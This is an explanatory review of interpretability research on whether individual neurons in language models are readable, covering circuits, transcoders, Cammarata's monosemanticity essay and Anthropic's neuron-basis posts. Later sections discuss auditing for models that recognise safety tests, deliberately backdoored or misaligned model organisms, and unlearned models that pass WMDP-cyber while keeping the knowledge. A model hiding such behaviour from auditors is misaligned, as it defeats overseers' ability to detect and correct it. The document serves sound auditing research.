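Early comparisons favoured learned latents over neurons. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on Pythia-70M in which about 100 SAE latents explained most of the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. However, the small circuits that the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Ameisen and colleagues also found that transcoders clearly beat neurons, but they discarded every neuron whose activation was below a threshold instead of selecting neurons by their influence on the output.

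Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four kinds of sentence, including some with another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". Each sentence was paired with one whose subject was singular instead of plural, or the reverse. They scored the importance of every unit on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs.

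The first change was to read the MLP activations, which have a privileged basis, instead of the MLP outputs used in earlier work. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller but did not quite close the gap with SAE latents.

They also changed how they scored units. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's value in small steps from its level on the partner sentence to its level on the original and averages the gradient along the way. In this experiment, it required ten backward passes and could still be inaccurate. The alternative, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by whatever number would give the same result on the current input. For instance, SiLU turns an input of 2 into about 1.76, so RelP treats it as multiplication by 0.88. Where the network multiplies two signals, RelP gives each signal half the credit.

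With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The number of distinct neurons may be even smaller, because the researchers counted the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units. RelP used simplified gradients only to choose the neurons, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

The connections were less manageable than the neurons. In a separate test, a circuit needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness, too many for anyone to check one by one.

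Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the same model. The method selected 257 neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful labels. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that closely resembled the groups of latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer, and the new answers fitted the group's supposed role. For example, when the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

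One neuron, labeled "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", had a large effect by itself. By rescaling its activation, the researchers could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found no task in GPT-2 XL for which changing a single neuron was enough. The two studies used different tasks and different models. Arora and colleagues suggest that the gated MLP blocks in newer models may allow more features to fit without making the activations less sparse.

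The 23 neurons are the most readable part of this circuit rather than a random sample. The researchers also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Some labels would have helped little without the trace. For example, one of the two neurons in the Dallas group responds primarily to Houston.

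### Latents that copy neurons

If circuits built from neurons can be this small, some of the latents that transcoders find may be copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They counted a latent as a copy if its read and write directions were both close to the neuron's, with a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 for each. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units.

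Copies made up a fairly small share of most dictionaries, but they were active more than ten times as often as other latents. As a result, they accounted for around half of all latent activity in late layers, and more in some models. In Gemma 3 4B, their share rose from almost nothing in the early layers to over 50% about halfway through the model. In attribution graphs, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested except one, where they made up about 38%.

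The copies also seemed to account for most of the latents' usefulness. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how the output of an MLP block in Gemma 3 4B responds to small changes in its input, and compared this with the transcoder's response. The similarity was about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The copies alone scored just as high, while the other latents alone scored only about 0.05. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers looked for latents that copied the 28 addition neurons found by Feucht and colleagues. Removing these copies' contributions lowered the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

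To find out which latents were stable, the researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one late layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as stable if the other transcoder in the pair had a latent with nearly the same reading and writing directions.

| Latents in the dictionary | Stable latents | Stable latents that copy a neuron | Other stable latents |
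|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

The dictionary with a million latents had only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the layer's neuron count of 20,480 (counting each sign separately). Going from 32,000 latents to a million slightly more than doubled the number of stable ones, so most of the extra latents depended on the random start. In transcoders of the same type, many latents that did not copy neurons stayed close to their random starting directions throughout training.

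However, the last column of the table is evidence against this. The number of stable latents that do not copy a neuron grew at every step, and in the largest dictionary they made up slightly more than half of the total. Some may be artefacts that this kind of training reliably produces. Others may be real features that lie between the neuron axes, and an even larger dictionary might contain more of them.

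Transcoders also kept the two advantages described earlier. Their latents matched specific two-word phrases in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons, and were more coherent than neurons at weaker activations.

In an example from Shabalin and Piotrowski, Gemma 3 4B activates three neurons in a late layer when it translates the Russian word for "red", and each of them also responds to unrelated things. Some transcoder latents combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. On text where such a latent was active, a neuron's activations formed a cluster clearly separate from its other uses. The model can therefore represent "red" through a combination of neurons even if none of them is specific to it.

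### What happens to the premises

These results weaken the second premise, that some feature directions are not neuron axes, mainly for late layers. A transcoder can learn any direction, so if it repeatedly learns those of single neurons, those neurons are probably natural units of the layer's computation. The premise remains much stronger for early layers, where transcoder features rarely copy single neurons and neurons each respond to many phrases.

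In the earlier example of a feature spread evenly over 4,096 neurons, a circuit of 200 neurons would retain only 4.9% of the signal. The 200-neuron circuit in the agreement experiment was almost perfectly faithful, so subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B can't be that diffuse. But this doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron can contribute to agreement in these sentences and do something quite different elsewhere, and "the subject is plural" could still be a direction with components on dozens of neurons.

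The third premise, that there are more features than neurons, loses one source of support. A dictionary with a million latents is not necessarily evidence for a million features, because in the layer tested, only about 22,000 latents reappeared when the dictionary was retrained. The layer may still have more features than neurons, since rare features may be the ones that two training runs fail to learn in the same way. The results for two-word phrases also still suggest that dense models represent many more specific things than they have neurons.

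The fourth premise still holds: a neuron indicates a feature only to the extent that its activation tracks that feature. But this is less of an obstacle for strong activations. In the Gemma layer used for the retraining test, a latent that copied a neuron was typically active about a third as often as the neuron, on a subset of the same texts. An auditor who reads a late neuron's strongest examples may therefore learn roughly what the matching latent would have shown. The neuron's weaker activations are more likely to reflect something else.

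None of this affects the fifth premise, which is about coverage. Arora and colleagues chose the neurons in their circuits by their effect on a task chosen in advance, which is different from reading every label and hoping that a dangerous one will stand out. To trace signs of distress in Gemma 3 27B, Shabalin and Piotrowski wrote a prompt that could elicit distress, traced the neurons influenced by a direction associated with it, and had a language model keep those that seemed related to apology or distress. They found relevant neurons, but they also had to know what they were looking for before they could begin.

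## Whether the neurons of current models are readable after all

The evidence from circuits and transcoders weakens the second premise mainly for late layers. Cammarata challenges it for whole networks, and he also challenges the third premise. In an October 2026 essay, he argues that researchers misread the classic examples of polysemantic neurons and that most neurons in current language models have one main function. If he is right, features mostly line up with neurons, and a network short of neurons would learn coarser features instead of storing more features than it has neurons.

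The usual account is that superposition puts unrelated features in the same neuron. Cammarata now disputes this. He thinks networks group related features together almost everywhere, and that people have often failed to see the relation. He had earlier helped make the case for the usual account by co-writing *Zoom In* (2020), which presented its best-known examples.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier from 2014. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* used it as evidence that single neurons have no consistent relationship to a network's behaviour. The same page describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

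Cammarata had seen the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times before he asked what one thing they might have in common. He then saw a V shape almost at once. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, counted more than a hundred such neurons in InceptionV1, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

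The neuron's response to the pool table is good evidence for this reading, because nobody could have predicted it from the label "cats and cars". It is harder to see what citations, HTTP requests and Korean text might have in common, though the neuron that responds to all three comes from a much smaller model than those in use today.

Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. Head Topics reports that in the new version, the neuron still detects cats and cars, and the V shape is the feature they share. The difference matters to an auditor who wants to know whether the network recognises cats, because the neuron is active for a cat, a car and a pool table. Its value does not show which of them is in the picture, and searching the labels for "cat" would not find "V shape". The neurons for x + y and x − y in the multiplication network had the same drawback for an auditor interested in x.

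Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that *Zoom In* presented as an example of superposition. He and Chris Olah found it in 2019, when they saw that a car detector fed into neurons that seemed to detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit that stores a feature across neurons for other features and then reads it back out.

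Gurnee and colleagues recovered the phrase "social security" from the summed activations of three neurons, which shows that overlapping neurons can hold this information. Cammarata also wants evidence that a later part of the network recovers it.

### Offshoots and a retrained image model

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron comes to detect something related to what it already detects, then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic.

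He also warns that a neuron may seem to respond to an arbitrary mixture of inputs only because the tool used to interpret it is weak. In a frontier language model, he found a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some base64-encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

How an auditor should search for a neuron's meanings depends on why they share the neuron. If the meanings are related, an auditor who has found two has some idea where to look for a third, whereas an arbitrary mixture means finding each one separately. Even when the meanings are related, a short label can leave some of them out. For example, nobody who read the label "text containing 'iy'" would expect the neuron to fire on "do it yourself".

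The best evidence against a shortage of neurons comes from retraining InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the network, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes developed since then to help deep layers learn. He found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

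He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. Smaller networks used one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. If a lack of neurons forced unrelated features together, the smaller networks should have been much less readable.

This experiment makes superposition an unlikely cause of the mess in InceptionV1's last layer, but it is weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 sorts pictures into about a thousand categories, while a large language model has to recognise perhaps millions of names. Anthropic's SoLU models also give reason for caution. They had more readable neurons than ordinary models, but the researchers suspected that some features had merely moved into weak activations, where evaluators did not see them.

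### The count of neurons with one job

For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. By his count, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand another 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3.

Each neuron has two poles, positive and negative, so it can have two jobs even if none of its activity is unexplained. If 90% of poles are clear and the unclear ones are spread at random, 81% of neurons have one clear job on each side. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so 2% to 4% of them would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

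Cammarata asks readers not to treat the 90% as precise. The figure depends on the threshold for counting weak activations, the layer, and what the rater counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two. In the small sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong activations. The tools can also make a coherent neuron look like a mixture. One tool listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron because it used only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

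According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

How many jobs the "iy" neuron has depends on the definition used. One rater could count a single job with offshoots and another could count three jobs, though both would be describing the same activations. Asking what one thing a set of examples might represent is also risky, because people are good at finding an answer. When Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the top sentences for random directions in BERT, the annotators found a pattern in 82% of the lists. Even a convincing unifying description therefore needs to be tested on examples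 that weren't used to come up with it.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's 1.7% and the later 90% are not directly comparable. He also quotes an observer who noticed that the most excited reactions came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while interpretability researchers called the essay fine. As recently as January 2026, *NeuronScope* assumed that polysemanticity is widespread.

### Predicting what a neuron will do

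*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November, is a stricter and fuller test of Cammarata's thesis, using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is not an independent test, because Cammarata is a co-author. The study considers three ways in which neurons could have proved unusable: they might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to too wide a range of inputs for any short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when they fire.

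To measure how much of the activity matters, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero each time the model ran. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

Tigges and colleagues then studied each neuron's role in circuits by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They grouped these patterns into "modes". Two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the others. This partly answers the charge of loose definitions, because the researchers group activations by their causes and effects instead of by how similar the texts look. But someone still has to decide how different two patterns must be to count as separate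 modes, and the researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

A rare mode can also matter more to an auditor than to the model's average performance. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. If a neuron had a similarly rare mode for safety tests, it could still count as having one overwhelmingly important role, because ordinary text contains few safety tests.

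AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways. In one test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.

Random text makes this test fairly easy, as it did for OpenAI's labels. It also matters how often the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and its description wrongly fits 5% of the others. Of 1,000 passages, the description would fit about 51, and the neuron would fire in only one of those 51.

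The next test measured whether a description captures a neuron's effect on the rest of the model. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then supplied activations that a simulator had predicted from the description. These undid 73% of the damage that perfect values in the tested range would have undone. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and perfect values would have recovered 0.008, the simulated values would recover about 0.006. This is better evidence than a correlation between predicted and actual activations, because it gives more weight to the errors that affect the model. It comes close to L4 (functional substitution) on the scale of Shi and colleagues, though only for strong activations.

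Finally, the researchers used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. It is encouraging that the descriptions worked outside the corpus, since labels based on one corpus often fail on another. However, this test confirms only one thing that a neuron responds to, and the neuron may respond to others.

Tigges and colleagues also included baselines with random directions, which readers need because people easily find patterns in random directions. The 95% and the 73% measure the quality of the descriptions, so neither figure shows that neurons are easier to describe than other directions in the same layer. The choice of model may also have improved the results. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons matched specific two-word phrases far more often in a mixture-of-experts model than in dense ones, although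 Cammarata reports that the two types of model looked roughly similar in his audit.

### What weak activations can still carry

The 92.2% figure is the best reason so far for an auditor to concentrate on strong activations. But the researchers measured an average over ordinary text, and auditors are often looking for something rare. Suppose the model's average loss is 2, so a 2.9% rise is 0.058. If a safety-test signal affects one token in 10,000, and losing it raises the loss on those tokens by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. A rise of 0.058 could therefore include the complete loss of more than a hundred such signals.

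Removing weak activations does not necessarily remove diffuse features either. In the earlier example, the safety-test feature shifts each of 4,096 neurons by 0.125 standard deviations. Keeping the strongest 7.8% leaves about 320 activations. If each neuron's activation is centred on zero in ordinary conversations, about 160 of the remaining activations are positive and 160 negative in an ordinary conversation, compared with about 200 positive and 120 negative in a safety test. The dot product with the feature direction still separates the two kinds of conversation with an AUC of about 0.9997, even though no single neuron is informative. Real activations do not follow bell curves, so the example proves only that a layer can pass the sparsity test and still contain a feature that nobody could find by reading neurons one at a time.

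How much this matters depends on what real neurons respond to weakly. Cammarata finds that they respond weakly mostly to things related to their main subject. A neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. This is compatible with Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that neurons are less readable at weaker activations, because weak responses can be related to a neuron's main subject and still be hard to summarise.

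### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Two unrelated inputs that activate the neuron with the same sign therefore push the model in the same direction.

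One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the answer "John" more likely. Its automated description, which is based on the inputs that activate it, does not mention the name.

The neuron also shows why the sign of an activation matters. This model's neurons compute SiLU(a · z) × (b · z), where the first factor is a gate that is nearly closed when a · z is strongly negative. For this neuron, the gate is open only when b · z is negative, so the activation is negative too. The neuron therefore promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector from the residual stream. An auditor who interpreted the vector without checking the sign would get the neuron's effect backwards.

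Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This result, from a different company and a dense model, supports Cammarata on the output side. Even a 1% rate would matter in a large circuit, because if it applied to each neuron in a circuit of 200, about two on average would be adding unrelated concepts.

The result is also compatible with neurons that fire on many unrelated inputs, as long as they have the same effect on the output each time. Knowing that effect is enough to explain why the model answered "John", but an auditor often needs to know which input the model has detected. A neuron might promote cautious wording in safety tests, in medical questions and in conversations with children. The label "cautious wording" would be correct, but the auditor could not tell from it that the model recognises safety tests.

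Even if every MLP neuron wrote exactly one concept, the residual stream would still have superposition. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons but only 4,096 residual stream coordinates, so the vectors its neurons write cannot all be perpendicular. An auditor could in principle know what each neuron writes and still face interference when reading the stream that later layers use.

Shone and Dunlap also tested an older worry, that a model represents a concept differently from layer to layer. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which they describe as an approximately fixed basis. This lets an auditor group neurons from different layers that write much the same thing, but it does not make the coordinates of the residual stream readable.

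### Facts that many neurons share

This grouping is useful because models rarely store a fact in one place. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so an auditor can use them to understand how the model recalls it.

Readable neurons help an auditor explain a model's answer more than they help remove it. Suppose a model prefers the right answer to the next best one by 6 logits, and 20 neurons each add 0.5 logits to that lead. Switching off one neuron leaves a lead of 5.5, and the model changes its answer only once 13 of them are off. If the same neurons also support other facts about the subject, the model will start to lose those facts too. Readable labels would help the auditor find the neurons, but switching them off would still disrupt whatever else they do.

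Research on unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget dangerous material, has run into this problem. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the same researchers examined 23 public models that other people had trained to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The figures here come from Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). The usual test, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. The models seemed to have forgotten the material, since their accuracy on this test had fallen towards chance while their general performance held up.

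Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. The researchers did not test whether these 14 models could help someone carry out an attack, but the result shows that a low score on the usual test is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone.

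Neurons helped explain how the models had passed. In the models with the best results on the usual test, certain neurons had become 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity but remained only weakly active on other text. Their activity added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer without erasing what the model knew. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the altered neurons were responsible for the loss.

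With other unlearning methods, the models seemed to calculate the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end, and the damage extended to text on other subjects. According to Infobae, the researchers think a method that truly erased the information might do badly on current tests, because dangerous knowledge may be connected to harmless topics. They instead suggest training models from the start with the dangerous information kept separate.

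### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

The second post also tested whether neurons could replace tools that researchers have to train, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of the neurons, and an analysis of what the neurons write to the residual stream. They used an AI agent to choose in some cases and a simple similarity search in others.

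The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One likely reason is that a trained classifier can add up weak evidence from many neurons, as in the 4,096-neuron example. A probe therefore remains the better choice when the auditor can name the property and has examples of it. Neurons are more useful when there are no examples.

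The researchers steered the model by pushing its activations in the direction of the vector that a neuron writes. This changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. An auditor can therefore use a neuron's vector to test a suspicion, for example by strengthening a concept and watching what the model does. However, producing a behaviour this way does not show that the neuron normally causes it.

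The most direct test of an audit used models that researchers had deliberately altered by finetuning, or further training. Some had backdoors, which make a model behave differently when its input contains a particular cue. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of the altered model with the same neuron in the original. They found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in earlier training, and that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

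This approach avoids one weakness of the sparse autoencoders in AuditBench, which may have had no latents for what later training added. The altered model always has its own neurons, and if finetuning reuses their functions, labels written for the original should still be informative. But the comparison needs an original model that lacks the behaviour. If a model learned to recognise safety tests during its first training, both versions would contain the signal, and comparing them would not reveal it.

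### How far the results meet the audit's needs

Specificity has improved the most of the audit's three needs. The newer descriptions can predict strong activations and even supply usable substitutes for them, whereas the neurons that Huang and colleagues tested often failed to fire on inputs that their labels described. The two studies used different tests, but the descriptions have clearly improved. An auditor who finds an alarming label now has better reason to investigate it. The auditor still needs to check which input caused the response for weak activations and for neurons like the one for "John".

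An auditor can now use neurons to strengthen a concept about as effectively as with trained tools. But switching off a flagged neuron will often leave a fact or behaviour in place, because other neurons also support it. The unlearning results suggest that after removing a fact or behaviour, the auditor should check whether the model still ranks the right answers first, and whether restoring a few neurons brings back what was removed.

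Coverage is the least settled question. Cammarata proposes understanding the whole network instead of searching it for a few alarming concepts. He expects the work to get easier as more neurons are explained, because each new explanation has to fit those around it. He also doubts that "deception" is a single thing, and expects it to consist of finer parts that nobody will know about without looking. This is a reasonable research plan, but if he is right about deception, an auditor who searches today's labels for it may not recognise its parts.

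Nanda's worry applies even to a finished map. Hindustan Times reports that he thinks it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because neurons that look harmless separately may do something dangerous together. Head Topics reports a similar objection, that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect into circuits. Tigges and colleagues have begun to explain these connections by tracing the circuits around individual neurons, but that is still far from checking every combination that might matter.

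Cammarata's 90% is the share of poles whose main job he could describe, not the share of dangerous features an audit would detect. If an audit did detect 90% of them, with the same 1% rate of false alarms as before, a clean report would lower the chance of a dangerous feature from 10% to about 1.1%. To measure the detection rate, researchers would have to take a set of dangerous features that they knew were present, including some spread over many neurons, and count how many an auditor found from the labels.
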